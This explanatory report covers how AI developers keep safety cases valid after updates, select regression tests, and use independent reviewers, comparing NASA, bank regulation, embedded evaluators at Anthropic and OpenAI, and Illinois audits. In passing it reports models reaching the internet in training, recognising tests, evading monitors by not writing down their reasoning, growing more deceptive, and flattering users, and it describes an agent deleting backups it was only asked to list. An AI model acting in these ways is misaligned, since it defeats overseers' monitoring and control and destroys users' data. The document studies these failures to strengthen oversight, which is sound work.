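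OpenAI applied a precautionary rule to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. On 7 August 2026, preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, where a model can break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for this finding before acting, work that did not meet the stricter requirements could have continued for another 25 days.

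The same precaution does not seem to apply to ordinary behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite a statistically significant regression on self-harm, relying partly on online tests that are poor at detecting rare problems. Holding every update until the uncertainty disappears would be impractical, but for self-harm a developer could at least state in advance how large an increase its online test could detect.

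In late November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds at which a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards before building a more capable model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If developers used perplexity alone to decide when to retest, it would have much the same weakness as training compute, because connecting a model to a company's payment system would not change how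 well it predicts text.

### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case contains claims about a system, evidence for them and arguments that connect the two. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and cite its failure on 200 hacking tasks as evidence. The developer would then have to explain why those tasks were hard enough and why the testers had elicited the model's full capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the method as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

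*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case's argument as covering one system in a given context. An update can change the system or its context, so a test result may no longer support the claim even if the original test was done correctly.

In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers can usually leave a safety case alone until the next design change or certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI is less stable because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and later changes, some outside the system owner's control, can alter its behaviour. The paper's "continuous evolution" pattern is a reusable form of argument for managing updates and redeployment. The paper also connects claims to live measurements and proposes software that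 revises the case after each round of design or testing and records which evidence supports which claim.

They build on the dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers attach measurable indicators to the case's claims, and software checks whether the argument still holds when the indicators change. Suppose a case requires a monitor to catch at least 90% of simulated violations, and the rate falls to 84% after an update. The software would mark that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. People would then have to repair the safeguard, find other evidence or restrict the model.

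The software can only follow connections that somebody has recorded. If nobody has recorded that a memory feature might affect flattery, an update to memory will leave the flattery claim marked as sound. A dynamic safety case is therefore good at catching evidence that people forgot to renew, but much less useful against effects they did not foresee.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines do not extend to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some of its suggestions would make safety cases easier to maintain. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being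 tested, block further progress if the rate passed a set limit, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

Several senior people would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each independently had a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one would notice it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But they would all be reading the same document, so if the training team had left out the relevant test, three reviewers might be little more likely to catch the flaw than one.

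OpenAI tries to deal with this by holding the leaders of the training run accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to look for problems early, but it could also give them a reason to play problems down. A reviewer who can order new tests, not just approve or reject the existing ones, would be a better protection.

Under the proposal, developers would also trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate training data or to grade other models. Mentions of goblins spread through OpenAI's models partly because later models learned from earlier models' outputs. If a developer finds that a grader model rewarded dishonest answers, the developer needs to review the safety case for every model the grader assessed, even if those models have not changed.

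An incident can also disprove a claim in a safety case. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, any safety case that relied on the training environment being sealed lost its main support. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

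### Four claims and three updates

OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception in AI models, to examine four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action against a developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces the claims and a list of the material Apollo will receive. The table matches that material to the claims and gives the most obvious weakness of each kind of evidence.

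| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, saved versions of the model and records of changes made during training | A harmful reward may be hard to recognise, like the one that favoured goblins |
| Strong tests do not provoke it | Evaluations and attacks by expert testers | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Behaviour that monitors have flagged | The monitors may have missed attempts |
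| Its reasoning would be detectable | Tests of the monitoring systems | A model may act without writing down its reasons |

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose employees have used a model in 30,000 sessions and the monitors have found no attempts. The 3/n rule used earlier for simulated conversations then puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts at about one in 10,000 sessions, assuming the monitors would catch every attempt. If nobody knows what the monitors would catch, the 30,000 sessions support almost no conclusion about the rate.

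An update affects the claims differently depending on what it changes.

| Claim | After further training | After a new system prompt | After a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Review the new data and rewards | Still holds | Still holds |
| Strong tests do not provoke it | Rerun all of them | Rerun those that use the prompt | Rerun with the tool available, and write new ones |
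| No attempts in internal use | Start a new count | Count new sessions separately | Holds only for work without the tool |
| Reasoning would be detectable | Retest the monitors | Retest if the model now writes less | Retest with the tool's activity included |

Further training weakens the safety case most, because the evidence from tests and use comes from the model as it was before that training. After 1,000 sessions without an attempt, the upper bound on the new model's rate of attempts would be about one in 330 sessions. At 2,000 sessions a day, it would take 15 days to collect as much evidence as there was for the old model. OpenAI could use the old model's record as a reason to expect good behaviour, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, so that expectation can be wrong.

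A prompt change does not affect the training evidence but may affect the fourth claim. An instruction to be brief could shorten the written reasoning that the monitors read. The monitors would then catch fewer attempts, and the absence of alerts in internal use would become weaker evidence too. A team that checked only whether answers were shorter would miss both effects.

A new tool creates new ways for a model to misbehave. Suppose OpenAI lets a coding agent send email. None of the earlier tests could have shown the agent leaking a file by email, so rerunning them without the tool would waste compute. The team needs tests in which email offers an easy way around a restriction, plus a variant in which the user allows the email. The monitors also need access to the emails the agent sends.

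Containment needs retesting when a model improves, even if the sandbox has not changed, because the more capable model may find a way out that the previous one could not. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems.

### Choosing tests by the impact of a change

Running every test after every update would be the simplest policy but also the most expensive, so engineers working on ordinary software often select tests by impact. They record which parts of a program each test uses, and after a change they run only the tests that use the changed part.

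A hypothetical AI developer has 5,000 tests, each taking one hour of agent time, and makes 50 prompt changes a year. Running every test after every change would take 250,000 hours a year. If the team runs all 5,000 tests after every tenth change and only the 500 most relevant after the other changes, the total falls to 47,500 hours.

(45 × 500) + (5 × 5,000) = 47,500

That is 81% less. The team could use part of the saving to write new tests or to repeat the most important ones, since a single run often cannot distinguish a regression from chance. It could also release an urgent fix the same day.

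The objection to testing only an update's intended effect is that a neural network has no separate part for each behaviour. A model uses the same weights to write poems, refuse dangerous requests and decide whether to obey a restriction, so retraining it for one purpose can affect all the others. The goblins, GPT-4o's flattery and the drop in Claude's score after an instruction to shorten its answers were all side effects that a test of the intended effect would probably have missed.

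The objection seems right for changes to the weights. Nobody can yet say with confidence which behaviours a training run will leave unchanged, so a developer should rerun every test the safety case relies on. The objection is nearly as strong for prompts, because the model reads the prompt before every answer. Adding a tool often changes the prompt too, because the model needs a description of the tool to use it. That description may affect the model's behaviour even in tasks where it never calls the tool.

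The objection is much weaker for changes outside the network. If a developer replaces only the classifier that screens finished answers, the same model still produces the answers to a fixed set of single questions. The team can therefore run stored answers through the new classifier and compare the results without querying the model again. This method is less reliable for longer conversations, because a blocked answer changes what the user says next.

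When a prompt or tool changes, adding a random sample of the unselected tests to the partial run would provide some protection against missed regressions. In the example, a 5% sample of the other 4,500 tests adds 225 hours to each partial run. If a prompt change made 2% of those tests fail, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.98²²⁵). If the change broke only four tests, the chance would be about 19%. If such a regression were introduced just after a full run, and a fresh sample were drawn each time, there would be about an 84% chance of detecting it in at least one of the nine partial runs before the next full run. Some narrow failures would still reach users, so every run should include the tests for severe harm, even when the update seems unrelated to them.

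The full runs would also show how well the team selected tests. Suppose the full runs and the random samples reveal 40 regressions in a year, 30 of them in tests the team had chosen. In the other ten cases, the team misjudged what a change could affect. If the share of regressions it misses does not fall as it learns from these mistakes, the team has good reason to stop selecting and run the complete suite every time.

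OpenAI already uses something like this mixture for dangerous capabilities. It runs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and experts do occasional "deep dives" to check that those tests still measure the right things. The interval between deep dives matters because a fault in an automated test will affect every release decision until somebody finds it. The developer should also do the next deep dive early after any surprise, such as an escape or a sudden gain in ability, because it shows that the developer was wrong about some aspect of the model.

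## Independent verification at NASA, in banks and at AI developers

Most of the companies described so far use their own employees to test the updates they want to release. NASA and US banks separated testing from development long ago. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began trying something similar by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### Three forms of independence

NASA created its Independent Verification and Validation programme (IV&V) after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A 2014 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, reports that outside reviewers learned two years after the accident that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified it. They recommended giving verification to people outside the shuttle programme. NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists three forms of independence,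 taken from the engineering body IEEE. The examples below are illustrative.

| Form | What it requires | Example for a spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers judge the software with their own expertise | They work out for themselves when the battery could run flat |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and which problems to pursue | The developers suggest navigation, but the reviewers look at the battery software |
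| Financial | The money comes from outside the development organisation | A project that has overspent cannot save money by cutting the review |

A central NASA directorate pays for the programme, although projects can also buy services directly. At the time of the audit, the chief engineer's office picked the projects where failure was most likely and would do the most damage, and a board led by the head of safety recommended which to fund.

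The reviewers report their findings to the project team and its managers, but they don't decide whether to accept the software. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) leaves that decision to the "acquirer", the party that set the requirements. The risk manager can accept a remaining risk but has to record the assumptions behind the decision, so even a review that is independent in all three ways may not lead to any changes.

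### What NASA could not afford to review

For the 2014 financial year, NASA identified 17 projects that needed independent review and paid for 13. The president's budget would have covered only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more at an average of just under $2 million each.

NASA had paid for the programme's building and transferred ownership to a university corporation, but it kept paying for the upkeep, which cost $82.8 million over 20 years, including $993,000 for a new roof. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, enough to review roughly one more project a year.

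In 2009, NASA identified the software of a communications satellite called TDRS-K as a candidate for review by the programme but had no money to review it, so the project arranged extra verification itself. This work was technically independent, but not managerially or financially. After launch, the software let noise from a gyro, which senses the satellite's orientation, interfere with operations, and the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit. Controllers sent up a software change to fix the problem.

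The auditors could not say that IV&V would have found the fault, but the programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function. The project's risk database had no record of the problem either, so other teams with similar gyros could not easily learn from it. Another satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was among the four projects that went without funding in 2014.

Financial independence prevents a project from cutting its reviewers' budget, but the government funds both and can still cut it. *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (Beard, 2025) reported a White House proposal to reduce the IV&V programme's budget from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. If running costs were still about $13 million, as NASA had forecast for 2018, less than $1 million would remain for reviews. The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025* records that the House of Representatives rejected most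 of the wider cut to NASA in January 2026, though that vote alone does not determine the programme's budget.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. For fifteen years the standard advice on checking these models was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It called for validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. Developers could do some of the testing themselves if an independent person reviewed that testing critically.

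The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's new credit model was trained only on data from years of low unemployment. A validator whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to overlook this, and one who knows little about statistics may not notice it. A third might object, but the lending department might ignore the objection. NASA's three forms of independence do not address this lack of influence.

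SR 11-7 recommended reviewing each model at least once a year and validating material changes. Retraining the credit model on data from a recession would be a material change, but correcting a label on its output would not. Banks often call this arrangement "three lines of defence": the people who build and use a model, the validators, and the internal auditors, who check that validation was done properly but do not repeat it.

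The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validation, monitoring and models from outside suppliers, and a summary of FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes "effective independent challenge". But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

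The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain within its scope, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's credit model but not to a support assistant built on a language model, like the one in the lost-card example. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more advice may follow. A bank can still apply effective challenge to its assistant, which seems to need it more because the provider can change the model.

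### Internal teams and embedded evaluators

An AI developer's safety team is in much the same position as a bank's validators. Its members can be technically independent if they did not train the model, but the company pays them and its executives decide when to launch. Their work can still be good, but it depends heavily on their incentives and influence. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and in April 2025 the company launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts.

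Staff who criticise their employer also risk their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear would make it harder for outside evaluators to get information from its staff.

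On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR noted that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess.

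Anthropic has done more to carry out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work in its offices, using company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

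These terms seem to have changed late. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. Anthropic has kept more control over some other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

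OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms thezvi quoted and the reports about Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legal advice; model architecture only with approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
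| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though METR sets its priorities within it |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI replied that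 evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That reply is plausible for a first trial, but the promise in September was much broader.

Financial independence varies too. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its work on developers' models, although companies provide access and tokens (credits for running the models). Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator; it pays Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025 (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They are surely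 right, because a firm that hopes for years of joint sales has a reason to soften its findings.

Outside reviewers can disagree with the developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report which argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Reviewers are more limited by time and staff. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

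Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objects that banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established procedure. He says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

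### The audits Illinois will require

None of OpenAI's four evaluators is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An Illinois law will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year to check this, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York regulate the same companies but do not require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

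The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they decide when a changed model needs new disclosures. These details come from the engrossed bill, whose wording may differ slightly from the final law.

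The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, including the powers of the senior staff responsible. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Under the bill, neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. It is unclear from the bill's definitions whether a joint business group would count as a financial interest. The developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

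The framework limits what the audit can find. If a developer promises a full assessment after every retraining, but retrains its model five times in a year and completes only three assessments, the auditor should report the two that are missing. But a developer that promised an assessment only when training compute doubles could leave 40 smaller updates unassessed and still get a clean audit, even if one of them was dangerous.

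### When the evaluator's test was wrong

Independent evaluators also make mistakes, and a mistake in a shared test environment can affect several customers. According to a commentary in SC Media, in summer 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models working in third-party environments had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar fault in which an environment from the testing company Irregular had internet access when it should have had none. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario. When two developers get matching results from one evaluator, both results may therefore contain the same error.

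This kind of fault can also distort a comparison between versions. For example, an evaluator might give 500 hacking tasks of equal difficulty to the old and new versions of a model, but accidentally allow internet access in 100 of the new version's runs.

| Environment | Old version solves | New version solves |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, as intended | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Accidental internet access | No runs | 90 of 100 (90%) |
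| All runs | 300 of 500 (60%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |

The six-point gain comes entirely from the faulty environment. A developer that took the gain as real might restrict a model that had not become more dangerous. A broken tool could also hide a real gain in hacking ability.

The evaluator can correct the result only if it knows which runs were affected. SC Media's commentary recommends keeping a dated record of each run that includes the test environment version, the network access actually in effect, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, any systems shared with other customers, and the location of the evidence. With these records, the evaluator could find and repeat only the 100 bad runs, when it might otherwise have to repeat all 1,000. If each run takes six hours, that would mean 600 hours of agent time instead of 6,000.

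Anthropic was able to recheck its own runs, but a smaller customer may have to rely on the evaluator. The commentary therefore proposes two contract terms. The evaluator would notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs for the fault. It would also make sense for the developer to record which release decisions relied on each result, so that it knows which ones to reconsider if a score is corrected.

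### Dividing the work

A developer can build some independence into its own procedures by dividing the work among five roles.

| Role | Responsibility | What this person should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident owner | Establish what went wrong and what a test must recreate | Declare the fault fixed without the test results |
| Test author | Write the test and define a pass | Change the pass mark after seeing the results |
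| Suite maintainer | Run the tests and keep the records | Discard a result because someone disputes it |
| Release approver | Decide on the release and accept any remaining risk | Edit the tests or choose the reviewer |
| Independent reviewer | Choose further checks and judge whether the evidence is good enough | Report to the person who wants the launch |

Suppose a company plans to release a new version of its coding agent on Monday. In June, an earlier version deleted a customer's backups when the customer had asked only for a list of them, so the company wrote a test for this failure. On Thursday, the new version deletes the backups in three of 40 test runs. The current version deleted them in none of 40, according to stored results. The launch team blames the test environment.

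The suite maintainer checks the records and finds that the team has a point. The stored results are a month old, and the maintainer has since updated the imitation storage service used in the test. The incident owner compares the old and new services and finds that the new one sends a confusing message that the customer never saw. The maintainer restores the old service and runs both versions 100 times overnight. The new version deletes the backups four times, and the current version never does.

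If the two versions were equally likely to fail, all four failures would occur in the new one about 6% of the time, so the launch team could still argue that it was bad luck. The test author cannot settle this by redefining a pass as fewer than five failures. The independent reviewer reads the four transcripts and finds that each time the agent decided the backups were duplicates and deleted them to save space. The fault is therefore real, though it isn't yet certain that the update made it more common.

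On Friday the release approver can delay the launch, remove the agent's permission to delete files and release it, or accept the risk in writing. If 500 sessions a day resembled the test, about 20 customers would lose backups every day at a 4% failure rate, so accepting the risk would be hard to defend. Removing the permission seems the best choice, but it changes the configuration, so the maintainer has to rerun the affected tests over the weekend.

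If the head of the launch team had also maintained the test suite, they could have dismissed the three failures on Thursday, and nobody would have rerun the test. If the reviewer and the approver still disagreed on Friday, the reviewer should be able to hold the release for perhaps two working days and take the case to someone more senior. A company with two engineers cannot fill five roles, but it can at least ensure the engineer who wants the launch does not control the test results.

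### What separation costs

Reviewers who are kept separate from developers can miss information they need. In the example, the launch team was right to suspect the environment, and a reviewer who never spoke to the team might have accepted the first three failures as genuine. Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Restricting whom Apollo can talk to may therefore hinder its work more than restricting its access to a particular file. SR 11-7 sensibly addressed this problem by letting developers do some of the testing under independent review.

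Independent review also takes time. If a company releases an update every week and an outside review takes four weeks, the reviewers will always report on a version that customers no longer use. They could instead check the release process and a few high-risk updates, much as NASA reviews only its most critical projects. Urgent fixes should go out after internal checks alone, and reviewers can examine them afterwards.

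Dependence on the developer for access is the hardest problem to avoid. An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs its models, records and staff, and may worry that a harsh report will end that access. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic gave it the widest access of any evaluator five months after METR published its criticism of the company's risk report. But Anthropic did so voluntarily and could decide differently next year. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but it lets the developer choose the auditor. A state agency could instead assign auditors from an approved list and bill the developer.
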